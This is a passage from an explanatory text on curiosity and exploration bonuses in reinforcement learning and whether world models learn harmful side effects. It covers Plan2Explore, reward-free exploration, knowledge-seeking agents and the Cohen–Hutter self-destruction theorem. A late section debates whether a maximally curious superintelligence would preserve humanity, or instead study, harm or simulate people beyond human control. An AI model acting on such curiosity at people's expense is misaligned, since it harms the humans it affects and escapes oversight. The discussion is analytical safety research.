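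The five networks predict only an average outcome. Sekar and colleagues treat each prediction as the centre of a bell curve and assume that every curve has the same fixed variance. The aleatoric term is then the same for every state and action, so the agent can ignore it and maximize the total uncertainty. The total uncertainty of five overlapping bell curves has no convenient formula, so the bonus uses the variance of their centres instead.

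If a vase breaks half the time, all five networks predict ½ after enough data and the bonus disappears, whereas a bonus for raw prediction error would persist.

The fixed variance is still a simplification. Suppose the disagreement is 0.04 in two places, but the outcome has a noise variance of 0.01 in the first and 1 in the second. If the uncertainty about the average is also bell-shaped, one observation provides ½ ln(1 + 0.04/0.01) = 0.80 units of information in the first place and ½ ln(1 + 0.04/1) = 0.02 in the second. Plan2Explore gives both the same bonus, so it can spend too long on noisy outcomes before the networks agree.

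Sekar and colleagues note that when the amount of randomness varies, their bonus measures information about the average outcome. An average can hide a risk. If opening a valve is equally likely to raise or lower the water by a metre, the average change is zero. Five networks that agree on zero produce no bonus, so the agent has no reason to learn how far the water can move.

Like a bonus for learning progress, a disagreement bonus can miss a harm that the data don't contain. If all five networks were trained only on intact vases, they may all predict that a bump is harmless, and the bonus is zero. If two of the five instead predict that the vase will break, the variance is 0.3, counting broken as 1 and intact as 0. The agent then has a reason to walk into the vase until the networks agree on the result.

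### Twenty tasks without practice

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a two-legged figure walk. The agent explored for 3.5 million steps without task reward. It then received the reward function, labelled its old data with rewards and trained a policy entirely on experience simulated by its world model. The researchers used three random seeds and gave every method the same kind of world model. The comparison included Dreamer, the agent Plan2Explore is built on, which had the task reward from the start.

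| How the agent collected its data | Average score over 20 tasks | Tasks on which it was the best method without task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | 564 | 10 |
| Prediction-error curiosity | 489 | 6 |
| Random actions | 342 | 4 |
| Dreamer, with task reward | 695 | not applicable |

Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's average without seeing any reward during exploration. Its advantage over random actions varied by task. Random actions gave better results on all three tasks in which a robotic finger turns a hinged object, which slightly weakens the case that the bonus will teach a model about objects. But Plan2Explore did far better than random actions at catching a ball in a cup, so the finger tasks don't show a general weakness with objects.

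### The cheetah test

The experiment most informative about side effects used a simulated two-legged cheetah. The standard task rewards it for running forward. Sekar and colleagues added rewards for running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. The reward for flipping rose in proportion to rotation speed, up to 5 radians per second.

They compared a Plan2Explore model with a Dreamer model that had learned only from data gathered while training to run forward. For each task, they trained a new policy inside each model without collecting new experience. The Dreamer model's policies ran forward well, but they failed even at running backward, and on all three other tasks they did only about as well as policies based on random exploration. The Plan2Explore model's policies learned all four tasks and beat the Dreamer model's on the three new ones.

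This is good evidence that exploration can make a model cover events that one task would have left out. It also shows that exploration can extend what an agent is able to do, because once the model predicts flips, only a reward for flipping is needed to train a policy that performs them. A designer could equally well use the model to train a policy that avoids flips, by making the reward negative.

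### More data or a different loss

Value-equivalent models can leave events out because their training loss doesn't penalize the omission. The gaps in the cheetah test came from the training data instead. Both models were trained to reconstruct images, so the loss would have penalized the Dreamer model for reconstructing flips badly if its data had included any. Dreamer's model also learned to predict the running reward, but this difference was small compared with the difference in training data.

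| Training loss | Data from one task | Data from exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct images | Failed on three new cheetah tasks | Supported all four tasks |
| Predict only reward and value | No result | No result |

The bottom row would test whether an exploration bonus also helps a model that doesn't have to reconstruct its observations. Flips are also less clearly irrelevant to reward than the vase, since a cheetah that tumbles stops running.

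*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) varied the loss as well as the data. It combined 24 bonuses with three losses for training the world model, all in one framework based on DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer. One loss reconstructs the current observation, another predicts the encoder's next output, and the third matches the model's state to the encoder's current output. The framework blocked the bonuses from training the world model directly, so each bonus could affect it only through the data.

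Curiosity bonuses with reconstruction gave the best results overall, though the best combination depended on the setting. For a walking figure, the matching method could transfer well to new tasks when the agent received joint positions, while reconstruction worked particularly well with camera images. All three losses train the model to represent observations, so the study leaves the bottom row of the table empty.

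The predictor in random network distillation does not model the consequences of actions. But when Keller and colleagues used the method to collect data for a separate world model, its average gain over nine settings was 20.1%, against 19.8% for ensemble disagreement. A bonus doesn't need to predict consequences itself if another module learns them from the data the bonus leads the agent to collect.

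The benefit was smaller in Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. An agent using the best model scored only 51% as much as one trained with task reward. After 500,000 steps of practice, however, an agent that started with the best model learned through exploration scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch.

### When a model learns habits instead of consequences

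A model trained on data from a single task can make wrong predictions even about places that appear often in its training data. Suppose a robot has always turned away when it came near a vase. A model can predict those data perfectly by learning that robots near vases turn away, whatever command they receive. If an overseer then asks what will happen when the robot drives straight ahead, the model may predict that the robot will turn and the vase will stay intact.

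Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, found signs of this problem. They trained models on expert demonstrations of four tasks and tested them on eight variations with new goals. The individual positions and actions were familiar from the demonstrations, but many combinations of them were rare or absent. In one task, the expert pushed a T-shaped block, so whenever it was far from the block it moved closer. A model trained on those data did poorly when the new goal was to avoid the block.

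They also held the state fixed and changed the action. The predictions changed less in regions where the experts had nearly always taken the same action. This suggests that the models relied partly on the experts' habits, though it does not prove that any particular prediction was wrong.

Contact with objects was the hardest part. When Nam and colleagues gave the models the exact positions of everything instead of images, planning still succeeded on new goals that required only free movement. It got worse on all the goals that required contact, where prediction errors often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand. Side effects such as a broken vase usually begin with contact, so a model that correctly predicts the robot's own path may still predict the damage poorly. Exploration should help by supplying the missing combinations, but their benchmark tests only models trained on experts' data.

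In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 control tasks and found that its errors were concentrated in states with little data. In a version of Pong, for example, the model could make the ball jump back into play after a point. They developed three measures that predict such errors without labels. One repeats a prediction with different random seeds and measures how much the results vary.

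When the measures were used as a bonus, the agent simulated several action sequences, carried out the one with the highest predicted error, and planned again every 16 steps. With as few as 50 real trajectories, the model could adapt to an environment it had never seen. An overseer can therefore use the same measure to decide when to stop the robot, or the robot can use it to choose where to go next. The seed measure may also rise when an outcome is truly random, which could bring back some of the noisy-TV problem.

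Robotics research has begun to use similar bonuses. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses ensemble disagreement to train a driving model before it has a task. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) rewarded simulated robot arms for images that were hard to reconstruct and movements that were hard to predict. The resulting vision model had 14.5% less error than one trained with the image bonus alone. Large movements tend to produce large prediction errors, so the raw error favoured forceful actions. The researchers had to compare each error with its expected level to reduce this bias. They judged the model by how well it reconstructed 3,000 images, so the experiment doesn't show whether the arms caused any damage or could predict it.

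### Guarantees for rewards that arrive later

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues studied the same order of events mathematically in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). An agent first explores without reward, then has to find a good policy for any reward function it is given, using only the data it collected. Their environment has S states and A actions, each episode lasts H steps, and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1.

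They proved that about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes are enough, leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms. With high probability, the agent can then find a policy within a small multiple of ε of the best one for every such reward function at once. One of those functions gives a reward of 1 at each step while a vase is intact. They also proved that the number of episodes must grow with S² for any method with this guarantee, whereas it grows with S for a single known task. In the room with 100 states, covering every possible reward therefore takes roughly 100 times as many episodes as covering one.

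Their algorithm gets this coverage by learning to reach every state it can:

1. For each state and each step of the episode, it invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and trains policies to collect it.
2. It replays these policies at random and records what happens.
3. It estimates the probability of each transition from the records.
4. When someone supplies a reward function, it plans with those estimates.

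Half of the 100 states in the vase room have a broken vase, so half of the invented rewards train the agent to end up in a room with a broken vase. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) replaces this procedure with a simpler one that reduces the error in the estimated value of any policy under any reward, and needs fewer episodes. The simpler procedure still has to collect data on the vase, because some of those rewards depend on the vase.

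Some states are almost impossible to reach whatever the agent does, so no algorithm can collect much data about them. Jin and colleagues showed that it can ignore them. They call a state δ-significant at a given step if some policy reaches it then with probability at least δ, and they set

δ = ε/(2SH²).

There are S × H combinations of state and step. The agent reaches each insignificant one with probability below δ and can lose at most H in reward afterwards. The total loss from ignoring them all is therefore below S × H × δ × H = ε/2, which is small enough.

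With 100 states, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, the threshold is about one in 800,000. If even the policy most likely to start a fire does so only once in a million episodes, the algorithm may ignore the fire. If the penalty for a fire is 20, equal to the most reward an episode can provide, the expected loss is 0.00002 and ignoring the fire is harmless. If the penalty is ten million, the expected loss is 10, half the best possible total.

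A designer could restore the guarantee by dividing all rewards by the largest penalty, C, so that they fit the permitted range. But the agent would then need to be C times as accurate, so the main term in the number of episodes would grow by a factor of C². For a penalty of ten million, that factor is 10¹⁴. If there is no limit on how bad the outcome could be, no number of episodes is enough to restore the guarantee.

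The guarantee therefore depends on how easily the agent can cause each harm. If the agent can reliably break the vase, the algorithm learns what happens by breaking it many times. It may never learn about a fire that is hard to start, however terrible the fire would be. The proof also assumes that every episode starts afresh, so it doesn't count damage done while exploring. Limiting that damage requires a separate constraint.

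### The worst rooms

An agent that explores one room may do badly in another with a different layout. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, looked for a model that supports good policies in every version of an environment. Their measure is regret, the difference between the reward a policy earns and the most it could have earned. Under some assumptions about the model, they proved that for every reward function with values between 0 and 1,

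regret ≤ 4γ/(1 − γ)² × e.

Here e is the model's average error along the path of an exploration policy that seeks out the largest errors. With a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is 39,600, so the average error would have to fall below 0.000026 to guarantee a regret below 1, when the largest possible total reward is 100. The bound is too loose to certify a real model, but it gives a reason to reduce the largest errors first.

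Their algorithm, WAKER, estimates the model's error in each environment from ensemble disagreement and collects more data where the estimate is high. One set of tests used rooms containing coloured blocks. The agent explored without reward, and only afterwards received tasks such as sorting the blocks by colour. Rigter and colleagues evaluated each policy in 100 rooms and averaged the ten worst scores. These were the results for sorting:

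| How the agent explored | How it chose rooms | Simple robot | Robot car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Random | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Random actions | WAKER | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Plan2Explore | Random | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Plan2Explore | WAKER | 0.71 | 0.89 |

In the worst rooms, the simple robot's model was almost useless for sorting unless the agent had explored with a bonus. Compared with the cheetah test, this is better evidence that exploration can teach a model about objects, because the model learned how the blocks move before any reward involved them. But the later tasks rewarded moving blocks, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would predict block movements accurately when the agent is planning for something else.

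WAKER also reduced image-prediction error on the worst tenth of trajectories. Policies that were good at their tasks generated those trajectories in randomly chosen rooms. The lower error shows that the model was more reliable in difficult rooms, but not that it could reliably predict a rare accident in an ordinary room.

### Agents with many goals

A wide range of tasks might make an agent learn the consequences of its actions without an exploration bonus. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a result of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. If an agent accepts many different multi-step goals, and its chance of success is never too far below the best possible, then anyone who can give it goals and watch its choices can reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities.

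The method makes the agent bet on how often an outcome will occur. For example, in a vase room where the agent can also mend the vase, its goal could be to walk into the vase 100 times and get either at most k breakages or more than k. Its first move commits it to one of these results. A competent agent will choose the more likely one, so the value of k at which its choice changes shows roughly how often the vase breaks.

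If P is the true probability of a transition, n is the greatest number of steps in a goal and δ is now the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent, the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a perfect agent with n = 101, the error is at most 0.07 when the vase breaks half the time. When the vase breaks once in a hundred bumps, the error is at most 0.014, which is larger than the 0.01 probability of breaking. The agent could therefore treat the vase as unbreakable and still satisfy the bound. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents don't need to learn such low-probability transitions unless they become more reliable or pursue longer goals.

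Some of the goals also have to depend on the side effect in question. An agent could be excellent at thousands of navigation goals without learning anything about the vase, because none of those goals would depend on whether the vase breaks. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They suggest that overseers could extract models from capable agents this way and use them to check plans. The theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, let alone to avoid harm.

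*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that choose partly at random or cannot see the whole state, and reduced the number of goals needed. Both proofs assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so they don't cover irreversible side effects, such as a vase that stays broken.

### Testing for a side effect that no task rewards

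None of these experiments tests an exploration-trained model on a change that no earlier or later task rewards or penalizes. Sekar and colleagues tested their model on flips by rewarding flips, and Rigter and colleagues tested theirs on blocks by rewarding the blocks' positions. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, come closer with a two-phase test. An agent first explores a small grid world without reward, and can restart it at will. It then has to fill in hidden parts of a scene, notice when the rules have changed, or plan a route to a target arrangement. The 129 problems don't focus on damage, but the format would suit questions about it.

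A direct test could use rooms with a fragile vase beside the path. Researchers would train three sets of models, all with the same number of steps, on data from the navigation task, random actions or an exploration bonus. Half the models in each set would reconstruct images and half would predict only reward and value, which would fill the empty row in the table above. The researchers would then freeze every model and take three measurements.

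- **Prediction:** Starting from a state with an intact vase, does the model predict breakage when the action would cause it, and an intact vase when the action would avoid it? The second half of the question catches models that ignore the action. For image models, the researchers should score the vase separately, because it covers so few pixels that average image error would hardly register it.
- **Use:** If a designer adds a penalty for breaking the vase and trains a new policy inside the model, does that policy take a detour in the real room? A policy trained only on the navigation reward should be tested alongside it, since it may break the vase even if the model predicts the damage perfectly.
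- **Reach:** If the designer rewards breaking the vase instead, how reliably does a policy trained inside the model manage it?

The researchers would also need to count the vases each agent broke while collecting its data. A model could predict well because the agent had broken a vase in every training room, and measurements taken afterwards would not include that damage.

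## What an ideal information seeker learns, and what it misses

If an agent never learns how vases break, its bonus may reward the wrong thing, or its training method may be too weak to maximize a good bonus. Experiments rarely separate these two explanations. Theorists can separate them by assuming the agent maximizes its bonus perfectly and working out what it would then know.

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely and optimally. The agent starts with a list of possible worlds, each a full rule for how the environment responds to actions, and gives each a prior probability. Each observation raises the probability of the worlds that predicted it and lowers the rest. In the most ambitious version, the list contains every environment that a computer program could simulate, and those with simpler programs start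 with higher probabilities. In *AIXIjs*, a website that demonstrates such agents, Aslanides explains that they differ only in what they value from AIXI, a theoretical model of a perfect reward seeker.

### Surprise and information

One kind of knowledge-seeking agent values surprise and another values information. Let w(ν) be the agent's current probability for world ν, and let ν(e) be the probability that this world gives to observation e after a proposed action. The agent's overall forecast is ξ(e) = Σ w(ν)·ν(e), summed over the worlds. For a single step, the two values are:

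Expected surprise: −Σₑ ξ(e) log₂ ξ(e)

Expected information: Σ_ν w(ν) Σₑ ν(e) log₂ [ν(e)/ξ(e)]

The second value is zero whenever all the worlds the agent has not ruled out give the same forecast, however random that forecast is. Plan2Explore approximates this value with five networks. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, define both values over the agent's whole planning period instead of one step.

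Suppose an agent thinks a vase either always breaks when bumped or never does, and considers both equally likely. The room also has a television with four channels, which the agent already knows are equally likely.

| Action | Expected surprise | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| Bump the vase for the first time | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Bump it again, after any repair | 0 | 0 |
| Change the channel, at any time | 2 bits | 0 |

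The surprise seeker keeps changing channels forever, which is the noisy-TV problem. The information seeker bumps the vase once and then has nothing more to learn from either object. If a fragile vase broke only nine times in ten and a sturdy one broke once in ten, the first bump would still give 1 bit of surprise but only 0.53 bits of information. The agent would then need several bumps to be fairly sure which kind of vase it had.

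*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced the information seeker and showed that it does not count noise as information. Aslanides (2016) ran approximate versions of the surprise seekers and the information seeker in a 10 by 10 grid for *AIXIJS*, the thesis behind the website. When the grid had a source of noise, the surprise seekers stopped exploring but the information seeker continued. In a test without the noise source, the information seeker had visited every reachable square long before step 200. It still had more to learn, because a reward dispenser in this grid gives a reward only some of the time, so a square that has given none may still contain a dispenser.

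### Predicting actions the agent does not take

A Bayesian reward seeker eventually learns how much reward its own policy earns. As Leike and Hutter point out, it does not generally learn what would have happened if it had acted differently, so it could avoid a vase forever without finding out whether the vase is fragile. Orseau and colleagues proved that the information seeker learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take.

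No other exploration bonus comes with as strong a guarantee that the agent will learn to predict its environment. The guarantee for reward-free exploration requires a limited number of states and a reset for every episode, while the information seeker's covers any environment on its list and requires no resets. The information seeker also plans directly with its beliefs, so it can use anything it can predict when it chooses an action. An overseer with access to those beliefs could simulate a proposed action in each likely world to see its effects.

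This kind of prediction is possible because each world the agent considers specifies what would happen in many situations. Suppose it considers two worlds, one where all porcelain breaks and one where none does. By dropping a cup, it also learns whether the vase would break. But if it treats the two objects as unrelated, it has four worlds to consider and must test the vase separately. Whether the agent can foresee the damage without causing it therefore depends on its prior, and the bonus doesn't supply a good one.

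The guarantee also holds only if the real environment is on the list, the planning horizon is suitable and an optimal policy exists. It ensures accurate predictions only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes. A computer also cannot simply calculate the ideal policy. Leike and Hutter proved that a program can eventually settle on a nearly optimal one, but nobody can tell from its output when it has done so.

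*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) points out a further limit that matters for irreversible side effects. The guarantee covers only what the agent could still do from its present situation. Once a hard bump has smashed the vase, the agent may predict perfectly what will happen in a room full of shards without ever learning whether a gentler bump would have left the vase whole.

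### An alarm that may never ring

Viteri and colleagues therefore compare policies from the very start, including opportunities the agent later loses. Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action permanently selects one of two modes:

- **Inspection** reveals at once whether the alarm will ever ring. The machine's display then stays off.
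- **Play** gives no such answer, but keeps the display on. The display shows a digit that depends on which button the agent presses and a colour that is random.

The agent knows exactly how the display works, so there is nothing to learn from it. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes. For bonuses that depend on beliefs, the prior gives a probability of ½ to an alarm that never rings, ¼ to one that rings at the first opportunity, ⅛ to one that rings at the second, and so on.

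Viteri and colleagues judge which mode explores better by asking whether someone with one agent's records could use them to fake the other's. The forger may use random numbers and wait for longer records, but doesn't know which world is real and has to succeed in all of them. The forgery's error is the largest gap, over all worlds, between the probabilities of the faked records and those of the real ones.

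The inspecting agent's records pass this test because a forger can copy the alarm signals and generate the display's output from the known rule. The playing agent's records fail. If the alarm has been silent up to some finite time, it may ring later or never, so a forger must guess the inspection answer. Whatever the probability of guessing "yes", the error is at least ½ in one of these two worlds. If a policy inspects with probability s, the error is (1 − s)/2.

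Waiting makes the playing agent more confident but doesn't remove this error. After ten opportunities without an alarm, it puts the probability of a later alarm at one in 1,025. It would be just as confident, but wrong, if the alarm were going to ring at the eleventh opportunity.

### Bonuses that choose to play

A count-based bonus rewards playing more than inspecting. The bonus is 1/√n the nth time the agent sees an observation, so n sightings of the same observation earn about 2√n in total. Over 10,000 steps, an agent that inspects almost always sees a blank and earns at most about 201. An agent that plays sees a blank about half the time and one of two colours the rest of the time, which earns about 337. Viteri and colleagues proved that every policy maximizing this bonus over 64 steps or more skips inspection.

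A bonus for surprise also favours play at every discount factor below 1. The first observation carries 2 bits of surprise in either mode, so the answer about the alarm adds no more to the bonus than a random label would. After that, the active display adds 1 bit each time it changes colour at random, while the blank display adds nothing.

Empowerment is a bonus for control that measures how much information the agent's choice of actions could carry about a later observation. With the display on, the agent can choose between two digits, which gives 1 bit of empowerment whenever the later observation comes from the display. With the display off, it has no influence over anything it observes. Every policy that maximizes empowerment therefore skips inspection to preserve the agent's options, and the agent learns little. An agent rewarded for control stayed at its starting square in the grid with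 lava and ice for the same reason.

Rewarding an agent for keeping its options open could protect a vase. In the 50-square room, an agent that can plan far enough ahead and can stay in place can choose among 100 outcomes while the vase is intact, but only 50 once it is broken. Breaking the vase therefore reduces the agent's empowerment by log₂ 100 − log₂ 50 = 1 bit. Of the bonuses in this comparison, empowerment is the closest to a side-effect penalty, but it measures only the agent's own options.

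An agent rewarded for information gain prefers to inspect if it discounts future information at all, and is otherwise indifferent. An agent that plays will eventually hear any alarm, and its average uncertainty falls to zero, so without discounting every policy gains the same 2 bits in total. The bonus sums information weighted by the prior, which gives late alarms almost no weight.

### When learning less earns more

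Information gain is not the only way to reward changes in belief. A second example from Viteri and colleagues has sixteen equally likely worlds, one for each string of four bits. The agent can see all four bits at once, or see three of them one after another and never learn the fourth. These are the total rewards without discounting:

| Reward for a change in belief | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
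|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Squared change in probability | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute change in probability | 1.88 | 3 |
| Squared change in the square root of probability | 1.50 | 1.76 |

When the reward is the absolute change in beliefs, summed over steps, an agent can earn more by learning in stages, even if it ends up knowing less. Consider an agent that starts with 16 equally likely worlds. Each time it learns one bit, half the remaining worlds double in probability and the other half fall to zero, so the changes add up to 1. Three such steps earn 3 but leave two worlds possible. If the agent instead learns everything at once, one world rises from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen fall from 1/16 to zero, which earns only 1.88.

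The two rewards that fail here both led the agent to inspect the alarm, so a designer who had tested them only on the alarm would have had no warning of the failure. These rewards also come from Orseau and colleagues, who considered them alongside information gain.

### When information gain is enough

Viteri and colleagues assumed finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, a prior that gives every world some probability, and an agent that does not discount. They proved that, under these conditions, a policy that explores strictly better than another by the forgery test also gains more information. If some policy can pass the test against all others, the policies that maximize information gain are exactly the ones that do. The same results hold for squared changes in probability, and for any other score that measures the agent's final beliefs with a continuous, strictly convex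 function.

The proof depends on the prior probability of the least likely world. If that probability is a and the average error across worlds is ε, the error in any single world is at most ε/a. With infinitely many worlds, prior probabilities can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no single bound covers every world, which is why the proof doesn't cover the late alarms. Even with finitely many worlds, the average error may have to be very small. If the agent assigns a probability of one in a million to the world where a particular valve floods the building, the average error must fall to one in 100 million before the bound guarantees an error of at most 1% in that world.

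Some environments make complete exploration impossible. In another of their examples, the agent's first action reveals one of two unknown bits and nothing afterwards reveals the other, so no bonus can make the agent learn both. Viteri and colleagues constructed a score that rewards every improvement in exploration, even with infinitely many worlds, but no general algorithm can calculate it. In a small planning study, a simplified version beat the squared-change reward on 18 of 22 sets of worlds, tied on two and lost on two. An earlier test had produced no wins.

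All these results assume exact optimization, and the authors built the environments to expose particular failures, so the results do not show how often a trained agent would prefer a display to an alarm. A real agent may also find useful evidence by accident during training. But better training would not remove the failures, because they come from what the bonus rewards.

### Knowing that a vase breaks and minding that it does

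Even the best of these agents values only information. The earlier agent, which believes that either all porcelain breaks or none does, would gain 1 bit from either dropping the cup or bumping the vase, so it has no preference between the two tests. If the vase is one step closer and the discount factor is 0.99, the agent tests the vase.

A small penalty is enough to change this when an agent that plans ahead can learn about the harm from something else. Suppose each bit of information is worth β and breaking the vase carries a penalty of c. Bumping the vase now is worth β − c/2, since it breaks half the time, and dropping the cup a step later is worth 0.99β. The agent chooses the cup whenever c exceeds 0.02β. But if dropping the cup reveals nothing about the vase, the agent can only learn whether the vase breaks by bumping it, and it does so unless c exceeds 2β, a penalty 100 times as large.

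The information seeker avoids some irreversible actions even without a penalty for taking them. Orseau and colleagues showed that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps, since a trap would cut it off from further learning. An agent that has to try everything may still destroy itself before it knows where the traps are. The information seeker is careful with other people's property only to the extent that it can still learn from that property.

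### Would a maximally curious AI be safe?

When Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he proposed curiosity as a way to make a very powerful AI safe. He called a maximally curious, truth-seeking system the safest kind to build, according to the company's summary of the launch discussion, reproduced on a forum page titled *Elon Musk Announces xAI*. He argued that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting than humanity (Fortune, 2023).

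The proposal spares designers from choosing whose morality to build in, which was one of Musk's reasons for it. It also gives the AI its own reason to keep people around. Suppose an intact civilization supplies g bits of information a year for as long as it lasts, while destroying it to study the remains yields G bits once. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, the intact civilization's information is worth 100g, so the AI preserves it unless G is more than 100g. The commitment to truth could also help, because an AI that reports its predictions honestly would let an overseer see harm coming.

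The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He liked the aim of understanding the universe but argued that it could not be the whole plan. Scientists are curious about fruit flies, he noted, and this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". An AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might also decide that it could study people more efficiently by scanning and simulating them than by leaving society intact.

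These objections apply even to an ideal information seeker, which has no preference between a happy subject and a suffering one if both are equally informative. The estimate of 100g also assumes that the supply of things to learn never runs down. Alexander expects an AI to lose interest once it has learned how flourishing humans behave. The theory partly supports this, because an agent cannot expect to gain more information than the uncertainty it started with. How long its interest lasts depends on what it counts as something to learn. If every future poem is an unknown fact about the world, the supply is enormous. If poems are random draws from a distribution the AI already knows, an information seeker gains nothing from reading another one, just as it gains nothing from watching static.

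Alexander also worried that random noise might attract a curious AI more strongly than people do. Noise would attract an AI that seeks surprise but not one that seeks information, so the definition of curiosity matters here. But Alexander doubted that anyone could make an AI curious in the chosen sense. Training can reward an AI for behaviour that looks curious, such as finding lost cities, but that behaviour doesn't show what the AI has come to want. It might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. An AI with that goal values having no uncertainty left, while an ideal information seeker values the learning itself, yet the two could behave alike throughout training.

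In a podcast of 20 October 2026, Musk again named truth-seeking and curiosity as the most important principle for making AI safe, though he accepted that the danger to humanity remains. The Chinese outlet 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) published a translation as *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). As an example of what happens without truthfulness, Musk cited HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders both to deliver its crew and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and resolves the conflict by killing them. According to Huxiu's summary, Musk expects a superintelligence to treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule them.

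The reserve fairly illustrates the best that curiosity could achieve, because observers who want to know how chimpanzees naturally live have a reason not to disturb them. But it protects the chimpanzees only while the observers want to know about undisturbed behaviour. Alexander proposed instead building AI that follows orders, because its owners could tell it to be curious and later tell it to stop. Musk now doubts that people can keep control of a superintelligence at all. If he is right, Alexander's safeguard fails, but the case for curiosity is also harder to make, because nobody could intervene once the AI had learned enough from leaving people alone.

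## Exploring enough to be sure: a theorem about irreversible mistakes

An ideal information seeker avoids inescapable traps because a trap would end its learning. Most agents explore to earn reward, and theorists often require that such an agent eventually do as well as it can in whatever world it is in. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and Hutter (2020; revised 2021 with Elliot Catt as coauthor) proved that, under one assumption about the real environment, an agent that meets this standard ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

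### What the theorem says

The standard is asymptotic optimality, which Lattimore and Hutter defined in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). Let V be the discounted reward an agent can expect from now on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V* be the most that any policy could expect from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment with computable probabilities,

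V*(h) − V(h) → 0 with probability 1,

where h is the agent's history so far, which grows with every step. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all past steps goes to zero.

Suppose one slot machine pays out two-thirds of the time and another one-third. A strongly optimal agent's probability of choosing the better machine must approach 1, while a weakly optimal agent may keep returning to the worse machine in bursts, as long as the share of its time spent there shrinks to zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents a strongly optimal agent called Inq, which is designed to explore more when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in.

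For any event E in the agent's history, the probability is 1 that E either happens or becomes inaccessible. E is accessible if a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed course of action, lasting a fixed number of steps, would cause E with probability at least ε, for some fixed ε > 0.

Now let E be the agent's destruction. Cohen and Hutter leave the definition of destruction open. It could mean that all future rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes and earns. They call the agent incapacitated if its destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some time it never again has a recognizable opportunity with even an ε chance of destroying itself. An agent whose motors have failed might be incapacitated in this way. But they acknowledge that destruction could also become inaccessible for esoteric reasons, without the agent being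 truly incapacitated.

Cohen and Hutter assume that no sequence of actions in the true environment leads to a value approaching 1, which would mean near-maximal rewards forever. They call this assumption No Heaven. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, provided such rewards don't fill most of the period it cares about. Without this assumption, an agent that knew it was in heaven could safely stop exploring. The asymptotically optimal agents that existed when they wrote don't need the assumption, because they keep trying everything anyway.

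### Why the agent has to keep pressing the button

Suppose the agent regularly passes a red button. The proof for a strongly optimal agent works by contradiction:

1. Assume that the agent presses the button n − 1 times and then never again.
2. Imagine a second world that behaves exactly like the real one until the nth press, and then pays the maximum reward forever. This world is computable, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it.
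3. The agent's experience is the same in both worlds, so in the second world it also stops after n − 1 presses.
4. In the second world, one more press would be worth 1. By the No Heaven assumption, the value of what the agent does instead stays below 1 by some margin. The gap never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal after all.

This argument holds for every n, so the agent must press the button infinitely often. Cohen and Hutter extend it to courses of action of any finite length. If each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 presses is 37%, its chance of surviving 1,000 is 0.004%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

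The agent can be almost certain that the button is deadly and still press it, because the guarantee must also hold in the improbable world where the button leads to heaven. A better world model may therefore help the agent foresee the harm, but it won't stop the agent from causing it.

The theorem doesn't specify when the presses happen, however, and they can become extremely rare. It also doesn't apply to most of the exploration bonuses that engineers use, because those bonuses don't guarantee optimal behaviour in every computable world. The count-based agent in the 50-square room stopped breaking the vase after at most six detours, and an agent that stops for good like this loses that guarantee.

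### Worlds that forgive every mistake

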